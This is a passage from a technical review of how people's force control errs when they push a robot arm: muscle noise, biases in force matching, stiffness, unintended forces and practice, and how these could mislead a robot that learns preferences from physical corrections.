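The count would look different if the noise were constant. Togo and Imamizu (2015), in *Normalized Index of Synergy for Evaluating the Coordination of Motor Commands*, write the two kinds side by side. In simplified notation,

$$T = e + c\,e\,z \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = e + \beta z$$

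where $e$ is the command to a muscle, $T$ is the resulting tension and $z$ is a random number with an average of zero and an SD of one. In the first equation the error grows with the command, and in the second it always has the same SD, $\beta$. With a constant SD of 0.5 N, 2 levels would fit between 2 and 4 N and 20 between 20 and 40 N. With signal-dependent noise, about 7 fit in each range.

Confusing the two kinds of noise can produce false patterns. In Togo and Imamizu's simulation, muscles that received the same commands on every trial still seemed to compensate for one another, only because some were noisier than others.

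A robot could likewise mistake random variation in a hard push for a deliberate change. Under Bajcsy and colleagues' rule, a 1 N difference between two pushes has about the same effect whether the pushes are gentle or hard, which would make sense if the noise were constant. With a $c$ of 0.05, however, 1 N is ten SDs for a 2 N push and only half an SD for a 40 N push.

Sensor error reduces the advantage of gentle pushes. The built-in torque sensing described earlier had an average error of 0.45 Nm, equivalent to 0.9 N for a push half a metre from the joint's axis. That is far more than the 0.1 N of muscle noise the formula predicts for a 2 N push. The formula probably also underestimates the noise in very light pushes, since the foot experiment found that the lightest forces were the least steady relative to their size.

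### Pushing a moving arm

People correcting a robot will probably control their force less precisely than people in the laboratory. Laboratory participants had a target on a screen, several seconds to reach it and a fixed surface to press against. Someone correcting a cup-carrying arm may push for only half a second, with no target force and no display showing how hard they are pushing. As the robot moves, it also changes the length and speed of the person's muscles, so the same nerve signal produces a different force. Jones and colleagues and Hamilton and colleagues also removed slow drift before calculating the variation, but a push on a robot includes that drift.

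Togo and Imamizu tested a task closer to a whole-arm push. Ten men pushed with one hand at 5, 10 and 15 N in 16 directions, holding each force for two seconds. However, the handle was fixed, and they measured variation in muscle activity, not in the force at the hand. Their results therefore don't give a value of $c$ for someone pushing a moving robot.

If moving with the robot raised $c$ from 0.05 to 0.10, the number of levels two standard deviations apart would fall from about 31 to 16. Both counts assume that the force people apply matches, on average, the force they intend, but people may consistently push too hard or too softly.

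## Systematic errors in the size and direction of a push

A person who pushes too hard on average makes a systematic error, which more pushes won't cancel. Two numbers describe its simplest form:

$$F_{\text{applied}} = g\,F_{\text{meant}} + o$$

The gain $g$ scales every push by the same factor, and the offset $o$ adds a constant unintended force. With a gain of 1.2 and an offset of 1 N, a person who intends a 5 N push applies 7 N, and one who intends 20 N applies 25 N. A robot that infers preferences from force would then overestimate the gentle push by 40% and the firm one by 25%.

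Researchers can't directly measure how hard a person means to push, so they give people a force to copy and compare it with the force they produce.

### The force-matching task

In the best-known version of this test, *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), a motor pressed a lever onto the left index finger of each of 12 people for three seconds, with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 N. The participants then tried to reproduce the force on the same finger, either by pressing down with the right index finger or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor.

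Participants came close to the target force with the joystick but consistently used too much force when they pressed directly. Compared with the joystick, direct pressing raised the slope of the line relating applied force to target force by 49% and its intercept by 0.53 N. If the joystick matches had been perfect, participants would have pressed directly with about 3.5 N for a 2 N target.

Later studies replaced the joystick with a slider and found the same pattern. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* (Teufel, Kingdon and colleagues, 2010) tested 28 people and found a 41% steeper slope and a 0.33 N higher intercept for direct pressing. *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* (McNaughton, Hope and colleagues, 2022) tested 138 people, who on average produced 0.47 N too much force when pressing directly and 0.27 N too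 little with the slider.

The error also varies a great deal from person to person. Across McNaughton and colleagues' participants, the direct-pressing error had a standard deviation of 0.76 N, which is larger than the average error. If the errors were normally distributed, about a quarter of the participants would have pressed too softly. Each person's error was still quite consistent. Scores from two halves of the trials agreed closely (estimated reliability 0.94 out of 1), and performance stayed stable throughout the session.

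### Why a self-produced force feels weaker

Shergill and colleagues attribute the excess to sensory attenuation, in which people feel a touch or force less strongly when they apply it to themselves. When the brain sends a command to press, it predicts how the press will feel and reduces the sensation accordingly. People then press harder until the weakened sensation matches the one they remember. The joystick breaks the usual link between moving one hand and feeling pressure on the other, so the brain has no good prediction to apply.

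A model by Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, adds errors of memory and prediction to this account. Participants feel the target force imprecisely and tend to remember it as closer to the average of earlier targets, so they remember weak forces as stronger and strong forces as weaker. These errors affect direct pressing and the slider equally, so the difference between the two methods at the same target isolates the effect of attenuation.

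Valè and colleagues compared two forms that this effect could take:

$$F_{\text{direct}} = F_{\text{slider}} + K \qquad \text{or} \qquad F_{\text{direct}} = K \times F_{\text{slider}}$$

The first equation describes an offset and the second a gain. The gain equation fitted better in every group tested, though only slightly for patients with schizophrenia. In a data set drawn from 121 people, $K$ averaged 1.61, which means that a self-produced force felt about 38% weaker than the same force from the slider. In another data set, $K$ averaged 1.45 for young adults, 1.71 for middle-aged adults and 1.97 for older adults, so no single correction would suit everyone.

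The prediction is also noisy, which makes direct presses less consistent. Suppose a person's slider matches average 2 N with a standard deviation of 0.3 N. With a fixed $K$ of 1.61, their direct presses would average 3.2 N with a standard deviation of 0.48 N. If $K$ varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.15, as Valè and colleagues estimate, the standard deviation of the presses rises to 0.57 N. They found the extra variation even when they compared direct and slider forces of the same average size.

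A rival explanation is that using the active finger dulls sensation in the passive one, without any prediction. Valè and colleagues tested this idea on data from an experiment in which the passive finger received half, all or twice the force that the active finger produced. Under this explanation, pressing harder should have dulled sensation more, but the estimates of $K$ stayed between 1.18 and 1.20. This supports the predictive account, at least for people pressing on their own fingers.

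### When one finger feels and reproduces the force

Shergill and colleagues also had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers, with each person told to return the force they had just felt. The exchange began with 0.25 N from a motor, and the force rose by an average of 38% per turn. Shergill and colleagues saw this escalation as a by-product of attenuation, because each person would feel their own press as weaker than it was.

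In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) object that two people exchanging forces don't feel their own presses the way someone pressing on their own other hand does, because each partner feels the outgoing force only through the finger that produces it. They therefore had eight people feel a force of 0.5 to 10 N on the right index finger and then reproduce it with the same finger. Participants pressed too hard when the force was below about 2 N and too lightly when it was above that.

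Walsh, Taylor and Gandevia reported the same one-finger pattern in 2011. When one hand pressed directly on the other, they found mainly a fixed offset, unlike the gain in the 2025 model. Valè and colleagues reply that Walsh's team had no slider or joystick condition for comparison, so part of the offset could have come from memory. This objection affects the estimate of attenuation but not the one-finger errors.

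The crossover at 2 N also means that a long exchange should settle towards that force, where the partners make no error. Suppose each partner returns 70% of the force they receive plus 0.6 N. An exchange that begins at 10 N falls to about 2.9 N after six turns, while one that begins at 0.25 N rises towards 2 N. Takagi and colleagues tested 16 pairs who sat side by side with a curtain between them, starting from forces of 2 to 10 N. Their exchanges did settle near the level predicted from the individual results, and one sample pair settled between 2 and 3 N. Shergill and colleagues started at only 0.25 N, so the rising forces they found don't show that the escalation would have continued indefinitely.

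Takagi and colleagues then repeated the task with 15 pairs who sat face to face. Of the 30 partners, 22 returned much less force than they received, and their exchanges faded quickly. The other eight behaved like people behind the curtain. Both members of a pair always fell into the same group, with 11 pairs in the first group and four in the second. One partner's weak press may have led the other to press weakly too.

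It is unclear why facing someone made participants gentler. They were strangers, so eye contact or discomfort about personal space may have played a role, as may seeing their partner's reactions. The experiment can't separate a change in how strong the force felt from a reluctance to press hard. It also doesn't show that people would be gentler with a robot, even one with a face. If they were, a learning robot would mistake their restraint for a weaker preference.

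### Stronger pushes

If the crossover were at 2 N, almost every push on a robot arm would be too weak, but it was much higher in experiments with larger muscles and stronger forces.

In *Effect of Force Level and Gender on Pinch Force Perception*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) had ten men and ten women pinch a sensor between thumb and index finger. Participants held a target force for three seconds while watching a display, then closed their eyes, relaxed for three seconds and tried to repeat the force with the same hand. The targets ranged from 5% to 60% of each person's maximum force. People pinched too hard at targets up to 15% and too softly from 35% (women) or 40% (men). Using the average strengths in the study, these limits convert to about 6 N and 14 N for the women, and about 10 N and 27 N for the men.

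*Human force reproduction error depends upon force level* (Onneweer, Mugge and Schouten, 2013) reports an experiment closer to a whole-arm push. Ten people pressed against a fixed handle with the right hand at six force levels between 10 and 160 N. They first matched each level using a display, then reproduced it without one. They used too much force at 40 N and below, and too little at 130 N and above.

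| Task | Forces tested | Too much force | Too little force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finger reproduces a motor's force | 0.5 to 10 N | Below about 2 N | Above about 2 N |
| Thumb and index finger pinch | 5% to 60% of maximum | Up to 15% | From 35% (women) or 40% (men) |
| Hand presses a fixed handle | 10 to 160 N | Up to 40 N | From 130 N |

A force of 10 N is strong in the first experiment but the weakest in the third, and people's errors at that force have opposite signs. This may be partly because memory is biased towards the average of earlier targets. In the pinch and handle experiments, people were most accurate near the middle of the range, as this bias would predict. In the one-finger experiment, the crossover where errors change sign lies well below the middle of the range, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. Still, the crossover probably depends on which forces a person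 has recently felt, so designers shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of the arm.

Sensory attenuation can't fully explain the handle results either. *Force reproduction error depends on force level* (2016) points out that participants produced both the target force and the copy with the same hand. If attenuation were the only cause, it should have weakened both sensations and left no error between the two forces.

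### Which result applies to a robot

The handle experiment is the best guide to how hard people push when correcting a robot, because it involves a hand pressing on an outside object and covers the 10 to 50 N that a person needed to lower the cup in the earlier examples. On this evidence, people are more likely to push a robot too hard than too softly at ordinary forces. The pinch study supports the general pattern that people press too hard when they mean to be gentle and too softly when they mean to be firm, but its values in newtons apply to the thumb and finger.

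The large errors in self-touch transfer less well to pushing a robot. *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* describes attenuation as strongest when the predicted touch and the felt touch match in place and time, and as weaker when the hand presses farther from where the person feels the touch. Someone pushing a robot doesn't press on their own body. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* found no weakening of touch in people's responses, though it found an effect for sounds. The effect isn't limited to fingertips, however, as *Increased upper-limb sensory attenuation with age* (2022) found that both young and older adults used too much force when they matched a force on their own arm. A person might also feel the robot's resistance less strongly because their hand is moving, but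 a gain of 1.6 for pushes on a robot would still be a guess.

If the handle pattern does apply, people's pushes differ less in strength than they intend. For example, a person with a gain of 0.9 and an offset of 6 N (values chosen so that the error changes sign at 60 N) applies 10.5 N when they mean to apply 5 N, and 42 N when they mean to apply 40 N. The second push should be eight times as strong as the first but is only four times as strong. A robot that assumes the applied force is the intended force would learn about twice as much as it should from the gentle correction and about the right amount from the firm one.

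The timing of the measurements limits all these comparisons, because a half-second push on a robot would end before measurement began in most of these experiments. Force-matching studies usually average the force recorded more than two seconds after the start signal. McNaughton and colleagues left out the first second because earlier work had found it highly variable. In *Force matching*, where people matched the force of one hand with the other, the matching hand overshot at first and its force later drifted down by about 11%.

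A person correcting a robot also has no force to copy. If they want a cup lower and can see it, they can keep adjusting the push until the height looks right, so a bias in how they feel force has little effect on where the cup ends up. The bias matters more when they give a quick shove or are looking elsewhere.

Movement can help people judge how hard they are pushing or pulling, even when they can't see it. In *Perception and control of low cable operation forces*, Hichert, Abbink and colleagues (2019) studied people with part of one forearm missing, who used shoulder movements to pull a cable like those that close some artificial hands. The participants reproduced forces of 10 and 20 N more accurately when the cable moved farther, although the force fluctuated just as much. When the cable couldn't move, the error didn't depend on the force over the range from 10 to 40 N. A soft robot arm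 that gives way several centimetres may likewise help people judge their push better than a stiff one.

### Errors in direction

A person can push with the right amount of force but in the wrong direction. The force at the hand comes from torques at the shoulder, elbow and wrist, so an error in the torque at one joint can change the force's direction as well as its size.

Suppose a person's upper arm hangs straight down and the forearm points forward. The shoulder is 30 cm from the elbow and the elbow is 35 cm from the hand. To press straight down with 10 N, the person needs 3.5 Nm at each joint, in addition to the torque that holds up the arm. The table shows what happens if one or both joints produce 20% too much.

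| Joint with 20% too much torque | Downward force | Forward or backward force | Angle from vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow only | 12 N | 2.3 N forward | 11° |
| Shoulder only | 10 N | 2.3 N towards the body | 13° |
| Both | 12 N | None | 0° |

By contrast, a forward push in the same posture needs 3 Nm at the shoulder and none at the elbow, so a 20% error at either joint leaves its direction unchanged. People can therefore be accurate in one direction and inaccurate in another, even if they control each joint just as well in both cases. Which directions are accurate also changes if they move to the other side of the robot or raise the elbow.

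A person can correct a push in the wrong direction by feel only if they notice the error. The discrimination threshold is the smallest angle at which someone can reliably tell two force directions apart. With a threshold of 10 degrees, a push could contain a sideways force 18% as large as the intended one without the person noticing. At 30 degrees, the figure would be 58%.

People can also perceive force unevenly across directions. If a person feels sideways forces as 20% weaker than downward ones, a push that feels halfway between down and sideways actually points about 51 degrees from vertical instead of 45. A purely downward or purely sideways push would still feel correctly aimed, so testing only those two directions would miss the error.

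Practice may not remove errors that depend on motion. In *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion* (2022), people tried to control a force while their hand moved around an ellipse. Their errors shrank at first but soon stopped shrinking, despite practice and visual feedback. The errors varied with the hand's position on the ellipse. This suggests that people don't control force and motion independently, and that the brain sends a motion command, which produces force through the arm's stiffness and resistance. Someone who pushes accurately against a stationary robot may still make repeatable errors at particular points along a moving robot's path.

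Errors that consistently point in one direction are especially harmful to the learning rule. Suppose the robot tracks height and distance from the person, and equal movements change the two features equally. With the shoulder error in the table, a correction that raises the weight on lowness by 0.20 also raises the weight on closeness to the person by about 0.05. Because every error points towards the person's body, the unintended change grows to nearly 0.5 after ten such corrections.

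Jin and colleagues propose using only the direction of a push, which removes errors of size but not of direction. If only the cup's height is wrong, a slight lean towards the person does little harm, because a push 13 degrees from vertical still improves the motion. The lean does more harm if bringing the cup closer to the person makes the motion worse.

### Overshoot in position

A person can also push the cup past the place they want, even if they judge force and direction perfectly. They need time to see that the cup has arrived and to stop pushing, and the arm may keep moving after they stop.

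Under admittance control, an arm moving at speed $v$ when the person's force disappears coasts for a distance of $m_v v/b_v$ before it halts, where $m_v$ and $b_v$ are again the virtual mass and damping. If the person takes a time $t_d$ to react, the total overshoot is

$$x_{\text{over}} = v\left(t_d + \frac{m_v}{b_v}\right)$$

The table's values are for a steady 10 N push and a 0.2-second reaction delay, assuming the arm has reached its steady speed by the time the cup passes the desired place.

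| Virtual damping | Virtual mass | Speed | Travel during the delay | Coasting | Total overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 N·s/m | 4 kg | 12.5 cm/s | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 80 N·s/m | 16 kg | 12.5 cm/s | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 40 N·s/m | 4 kg | 25 cm/s | 5.0 cm | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 40 N·s/m | 16 kg | 25 cm/s | 5.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 15.0 cm |

Halving the damping makes the arm easier to move but more than doubles the overshoot. Once people know how the arm responds, they can reduce the overshoot by easing off before the cup arrives. New users, and those who switch between robots with different settings, know less about when to ease off.

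A person who pushes the cup too far will often pull it back. A robot that treats the push and the pull as separate corrections might conclude that the person changed their mind. Adding up the force over time works better. If the arm starts and ends at rest under admittance control, the integral of force over the whole movement equals the damping $b_v$ times the final displacement. With a damping of 80 N·s/m, a cup that ends 5 cm lower gives a total of 4 N·s, whether it went there directly or dropped 10 cm and came back up. The overshoot affects the total only if the person doesn't fully correct it.

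An arm under impedance control coasts less because its spring resists the motion, but its slow start can still mislead people. On the soft arm from earlier, 10 N is enough to lower the cup by the desired 3.3 cm, but an impatient person may push with 20 N. The cup then passes the desired height after about 0.14 seconds. By the time the person reacts, 0.2 seconds later, it is 6.1 cm down. Once they let go, the spring pulls the arm back towards its planned path, so the cup doesn't stay too low. But if the robot has been learning throughout the push, the extra force has already changed its preference weights.

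Position may still be a steadier guide than force. In *Force reproduction error depends on force level*, people also reproduced hand positions while a machine pushed against them with a constant force, and the strength of that force did not affect their position error. People may therefore judge where they have put the cup equally accurately whether the robot's arm is soft or stiff.

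## Co-contraction and other forces people do not intend

The errors described so far come from people misjudging a deliberate push. A person can also press on a robot unintentionally because their arm is tense. Co-contraction means tensing opposing muscles together, which stiffens a joint while producing little net force. Suppose the muscles that bend the elbow exert a torque of 6 Nm and those that straighten it exert 4 Nm, leaving a net torque of 2 Nm. If the person tenses up and both torques rise by 10 Nm, the net torque is still 2 Nm. But tense muscles resist stretching more than slack ones, so the elbow now holds its position much more firmly.

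### Why people stiffen their arms

Muscle stiffness resists a disturbance before a person can react. *Endpoint stiffness magnitude increases linearly with a stronger power grasp* (Takagi, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a screwdriver that slips out of a screw. Visual feedback takes about 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to catch the tool, but muscles that are already tense pull the hand back at once.

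People can direct this stiffness where they need it. In *The central nervous system stabilizes unstable dynamics by learning optimal impedance* (Burdet, Osu and colleagues, 2001), people reached forwards while holding a robot that pushed the hand further sideways whenever it strayed from a straight line. With training, they tightened the muscles that control side-to-side movement more than those that control forward movement (Innovations Report, *Stiff challenge to instability*).

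Co-contraction also helps with accuracy. *Role of Cocontraction in Arm Movement Accuracy* (Gribble, Mullin and colleagues, 2003) found that people co-contracted more when they reached for smaller targets, and their movements varied less. This seems to conflict with signal-dependent noise, since more muscle activity should mean more random variation. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, a modelling paper, resolves the conflict by assuming that noise depends mainly on the difference between two opposing muscles' activity and only slightly on the total. If the two muscles go from 30% and 10% of full activity to 60% and 40%, total activity rises by 150%, but the noise in this model rises by only about 8%. The formula was chosen to match experiments in which co-contraction didn't make movements more variable, so it doesn't explain that finding.

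In *Agonist-antagonist muscular co-contraction improves rapid corrective responses*, people who slightly co-contracted their arm muscles responded faster and more accurately when a machine disturbed their arm. The muscles that bend the elbow worked less hard than they would to hold up a one-pound weight. Doubling the activity of a single muscle group helped less, which suggests that people also benefit from having both muscle groups ready to act.

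The main drawback of co-contraction is that opposing muscles use energy to cancel each other out. *A Computational Model of Limb Impedance Control* treats co-contraction as a trade between energy and accuracy, and predicts more of it as the task demands more precision. Stiffness can also hinder movement. *Perturbing reach elicits anticipatory responses in transport and grasp* found no co-contraction in the finger and thumb muscles of people who expected a disturbance while reaching for an object, perhaps because stiff fingers would have been harder to open.

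People also relax as they learn. In an experiment described in *Muscle patterns underlying voluntary modulation of co-contraction*, co-contraction was high when people first felt a robot's unfamiliar forces, then fell rapidly. A new user's first few corrections may therefore come from an unusually stiff arm.

### How one force can mean different things

For small movements, an arm behaves roughly like a spring that pulls the hand towards the place where the person wants it:

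$$F = K\,(x_{\text{wanted}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

Here $K$ is the stiffness of the arm. A force of 10 N can mean that the person wants their hand 10 cm from where it is, if their arm's stiffness is 100 N/m, or 2.5 cm away, if it is 400 N/m. The robot measures the force and the hand's actual position but not the arm's stiffness or the position the person wants, so it can't solve for either.

Researchers face the same problem when they study movement. *Features of Free Motion Persist in Constrained Actions* rearranges a version of this equation to calculate the path along which a person's hand would exert no force. The calculation requires values for the arm's stiffness and damping, and it assumes both stay constant during the movement.

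The ambiguity remains when the robot yields. Under impedance control, the robot's own spring, with stiffness $k$, pulls the hand back towards the planned path. If the person wants the hand a distance $d$ from that path, the two springs balance when

$$F = \frac{K\,k}{K + k}\,d$$

The table shows what happens when a person wants the cup 10 cm lower but doesn't adjust their push after seeing the result.

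| Robot's stiffness | Relaxed arm (100 N/m) | Tense arm (400 N/m) | Ratio of forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 5.0 N, cup drops 5.0 cm | 8.0 N, cup drops 8.0 cm | 1.6 |
| 300 N/m | 7.5 N, cup drops 2.5 cm | 17.1 N, cup drops 5.7 cm | 2.3 |
| 1500 N/m | 9.4 N, cup drops 0.6 cm | 31.6 N, cup drops 2.1 cm | 3.4 |

On the 300 N/m robot, the rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use would change the weights about 2.3 times as much for the tense person, although both people want the same thing. Measuring displacement as well as force doesn't help, because both rise by the same factor. As with errors in judging force, the problem is worst for quick pushes.

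Tensing the arm can increase the force on the robot even when the person's wishes haven't changed. Suppose a hand rests on a robot that barely yields, and the robot's path runs 2 cm from where the hand would settle by itself. A relaxed arm presses with 2 N. If a sudden noise makes the person tense up, raising the arm's stiffness to 400 N/m, the arm presses with 8 N, as much as in many deliberate corrections.

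### How stiff people's arms are

To measure an arm's stiffness, researchers move the hand slightly and record how hard it pulls back before the person can react. Fortineau, Siegler and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human arm endpoint-impedance in rhythmic human-robot interaction exhibits cyclic variations* with 31 people who moved a robot's handle up and down to bounce a virtual ball. The robot occasionally jolted the handle for less than 60 milliseconds, and only 55% of participants said they had noticed. A model with a spring, a damper and a mass accounted for about 95% of the hand's response.

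Fortineau and colleagues compared their measurements with those from earlier studies.

| Task | Arm stiffness |
|---|---|
| Bouncing a virtual ball | 45 to 445 N/m |
| Preparing for a ball's impact | 44 to 189 N/m |
| Welding together with a robot, along the direction of movement | 49 to 339 N/m |
| Reaching from one point to another | 150 to 700 N/m |

Both stiffness values in the examples above, 100 and 400 N/m, are therefore realistic. Stiffness also changes quickly. In the ball-bouncing task, it rose from an average of 125 N/m shortly after one bounce to 191 N/m shortly before the next. A value measured at the start of a push may therefore be wrong by the end.

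The same arm is also stiffer in some directions than in others. Takagi and colleagues seated ten people at a robot, asked them to grip its handle with a set force, and moved the hand 7 mm in eight directions. With the hand in front of the body, the averages were as follows.

| Grip force | Side-to-side stiffness | Forward-and-back stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 49 N/m | 167 N/m |
| 10 N | 52 N/m | 182 N/m |
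| 15 N | 52 N/m | 192 N/m |
| 20 N | 53 N/m | 205 N/m |

This difference can turn a push away from the direction the person wants. Suppose a robot holds the hand still while the person wants it 3 cm further forward and 3 cm further to the right. With the average stiffness that Takagi and colleagues measured at the lightest grip, including the small forces that link the two directions, the hand pushes forward with about 4.6 N and to the right with about 1.0 N. The push points 13 degrees from straight ahead instead of 45 degrees. A robot that infers the goal from the direction of the force would conclude that the person mostly wants the cup further away. Unlike the direction errors described earlier, this one can occur even when the torque at every joint is correct.

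### How a stiff arm can make a robot oscillate

Under admittance control, a stiff arm can produce forces that neither the person nor the designer intended. If a small disturbance moves the handle to the right, the person's arm pulls it back to the left, the force sensor registers the pull, and the controller drives the robot left. Motors and filters take time to respond, so the robot is still moving left when the hand reaches its resting place. It carries the hand too far, the arm pulls the other way, and the cycle repeats. A stiffer arm pulls harder for the same displacement, so each swing can be larger than the last.

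A simple model shows how stiff the arm can be before this happens. If the robot's speed follows the controller's command with a lag of about $\tau$ seconds, the swings die away only if

$$K < \frac{b_v}{\tau} + \frac{b_v^2}{m_v}$$

where $b_v$ and $m_v$ are the virtual damping and mass, as before. With a virtual mass of 4 kg and a lag of 0.05 seconds, the limit is 1200 N/m for a damping of 40 N·s/m, 500 N/m for 20 and 225 N/m for 10. At the lowest setting, the robot would be steady in the hands of someone with an arm stiffness of 100 N/m and would oscillate for someone at 400 N/m. The model leaves out the arm's own damping, which would raise these limits somewhat.

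*Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* reviews research that identifies the stiffness of whatever the robot touches as the main cause of instability, and higher damping as a remedy. But damping set for the stiffest likely arm makes the robot sluggish for everyone else.

*A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) notes that a person holding an unstable robot stiffens their arm to steady it. This natural reaction works with a slipping screwdriver, but it can make an admittance-controlled robot more unstable by pushing the stiffness further past the limit.

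A learning robot may then interpret the swings as corrections. Forces in opposite directions would cancel over many swings, but a short push may not last that long. At the limit for the lowest damping above, the robot swings about once a second, so a half-second push would cover only half a swing. Errors in cup tilt don't cancel, because tilt counts the same in either direction.

### What muscle sensors can resolve

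Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through sensors on the skin. In the elbow example at the start of this section, EMG can detect that both sets of muscles are tensing harder, which a force sensor would miss because the net torque stays at 2 Nm.

Takagi and colleagues tested this with another ten people by recording from six muscles around the elbow and shoulder. As people tightened their grip from 5 to 20 N, the activity of opposing muscles rose at both joints, and the arm's forward-and-back stiffness rose from 129 to 168 N/m. So at least some of the extra stiffness came from the arm rather than from a firmer hold on the handle, but the experiment can't show how much.

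EMG responds quickly enough to follow changes within a movement, but researchers have to calibrate it for different arm postures. Takagi and colleagues suggest grip force as a cheaper guide. A sensor in the handle can measure it, and in their earlier work the load on the hand didn't affect it. However, grip force shows that the arm has become stiffer overall, but not in which direction.

Grip force also explains only a modest part of the variation in stiffness. Across the first ten participants, quadrupling the grip force raised average forward-and-back stiffness by 23%. Takagi and colleagues' overall measure of stiffness, which combines two directions, differed between people by up to a factor of ten, or roughly a factor of three in each direction. A robot would probably benefit more from measuring a particular user's normal stiffness than from tracking the grip of someone whose normal stiffness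 it hasn't measured.

Measuring that normal stiffness takes time. Fortineau and colleagues combined about 32 jolts for each person and condition. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for a person's stiffness averaged 52 N/m wide at one point in the bouncing movement and 89 N/m at another, which is large compared with average stiffnesses of 125 to 191 N/m. A half-second correction leaves time for only a few jolts, so the robot would have to measure the user's normal stiffness beforehand.

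*On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (2025) cites a 2016 admittance controller that uses EMG measurements of co-contraction. Such a controller can add damping when the user tenses up. Learning the user's preferences is harder than adjusting damping, because even a perfect stiffness measurement shows only where the arm is pulling the hand, which may not be where the person wants the robot to go.

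### Forces from people told to apply none

The clearest evidence of unintended force comes from people who were trying not to push. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) asked 59 students to hold a robot's handle as it moved around a horizontal ellipse, 30 cm by 10 cm, and to move with the robot without dragging it or pushing against it. A buzzer sounded if they loosened their grip, so they couldn't reduce the force by barely holding on. The robot was so stiff that their forces had almost no effect on its path.

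When people draw curves, they slow down in tight bends and speed up on straighter stretches. The speed follows a rule known as the one-third power law:

$$v = C\,r^{\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the curve, $C$ sets the overall speed, and $\beta$ is about 1/3 for human movement. Edraki and colleagues compared this natural profile with one that kept the speed constant ($\beta = 0$) and one that exaggerated the changes in speed ($\beta = 2/3$). Each lap took three seconds. The ellipse's dimensions give the following speeds.

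| Speed profile | At the tight ends | On the flatter sides |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 22 cm/s | 22 cm/s |
| Natural | 10 cm/s | 31 cm/s |
| Exaggerated | 6 cm/s | 51 cm/s |

In the first experiment, 18 blindfolded people tried all three profiles in both directions around the ellipse. None of them managed to avoid applying force. Even with the natural profile, they typically exerted about 1 to 2 N, and significantly more with the other two. The direction of travel made little difference overall, which suggests that the shape and strength of the arm weren't the main cause. But Edraki and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the direction tests only some of the arm's physical limits.

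The errors were systematic. When the robot turned faster than the natural profile, people lagged behind and dragged on it, and when it turned more slowly, they pushed ahead, as if their arms were partly following the natural speed instead of the robot's. Each person's pattern differed from other people's but repeated from lap to lap.

A small timing error is enough to produce such a force. A person's arm with a stiffness of 150 N/m exerts 1.5 N when the hand is 1 cm from where the arm would put it. At 22 cm/s, the robot covers that distance in less than a twentieth of a second.

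The arm's inertia probably contributes too. At the tight ends of the ellipse, a 3 kg mass on the handle would press outwards with about 9 N at constant speed but only about 2 N in the natural profile. Edraki and colleagues attached such a mass, roughly the weight of an arm, and compared its forces with those from two people. When the people let the robot drag their arm, their forces rose and fell similarly to the mass's. When they actively followed the robot, their forces shrank, but the similarity disappeared only in the natural profile. With only two people, this evidence is suggestive but not firm.

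*NeglectARm3D* reports forces of a similar size in a different task. When a robot guided healthy adults' hands to targets at an average of 10 cm/s, the average force between hand and robot was 2.6 N.

Such small forces matter if the robot learns throughout the contact. Suppose a person holds a cup-carrying arm for five seconds, presses down with 10 N for half a second and otherwise drags on it with 1.5 N. The deliberate push adds up to 5 N·s and the drag to almost 7 N·s. A robot that counts every time step equally and has speed among its features, as in the first user study, could learn more from the drag than from the push. It might infer that the person wants it to slow down, when they only meant to lower the cup.

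### Whether practice helps

Edraki and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people could learn to follow the robot better. It had 41 participants in six groups, and each group practised one speed profile for about an hour a day on three consecutive days, for a total of 1,440 laps. Three groups wore blindfolds. The other three watched a cursor that moved around an ellipse on a screen and turned green when they applied little force and red when they applied too much. The standard became stricter as they improved.

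Forces fell between the first and third days only in the two groups that practised an unnatural profile with the cursor. The link between force and the robot's turning speed also weakened in these groups, so people hadn't just become gentler throughout the lap. The blindfolded groups didn't improve significantly with any profile. The group that practised the natural profile with the cursor didn't either, perhaps because their forces were already near the lowest that people can manage.

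*Humans Need Augmented Feedback to Physically Track Non-Biological Robot Movements* (Edraki, Maurice and Sternad, 2023) had already analyzed the same experiment more simply, by counting how many people in each group reduced their average force.

| Speed profile | Improved with the cursor | Improved blindfolded |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Constant | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Exaggerated | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

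Even after three days, the people who practised unnatural profiles didn't apply less force than they had with the natural profile before any training. The groups were small, but the result matches an earlier study. *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction* (Maurice, Huber and colleagues, 2018) found that practice and visual feedback reduced the force people applied to a robot with an unnatural speed profile, but never below the level for the natural one. That study didn't monitor grip, so some participants may have improved by holding the handle more loosely. The buzzer in the later experiments rules out that explanation.

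Seeing the cursor didn't reduce the force people applied straight away, so any benefit must have come through practice. The cursor showed both where the robot was and how much force the person was applying, while the blindfolded groups saw neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the motion from that of seeing the force. Someone correcting a cup-carrying robot is between these two conditions, because they can see the arm move but have no display of how hard they are pushing.

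## Fatigue and the cost of effort

Fatigue builds up over minutes or hours and can affect a whole series of corrections, whereas a tense arm can relax within seconds. Tired muscles produce less force and hold it less steadily. The same force also feels larger to tired people, and they become less willing to exert themselves. For a robot that learns from pushes, the loss of willingness probably matters most, because an ordinary correction needs only a small part of most people's strength.

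### Weaker and less steady muscles

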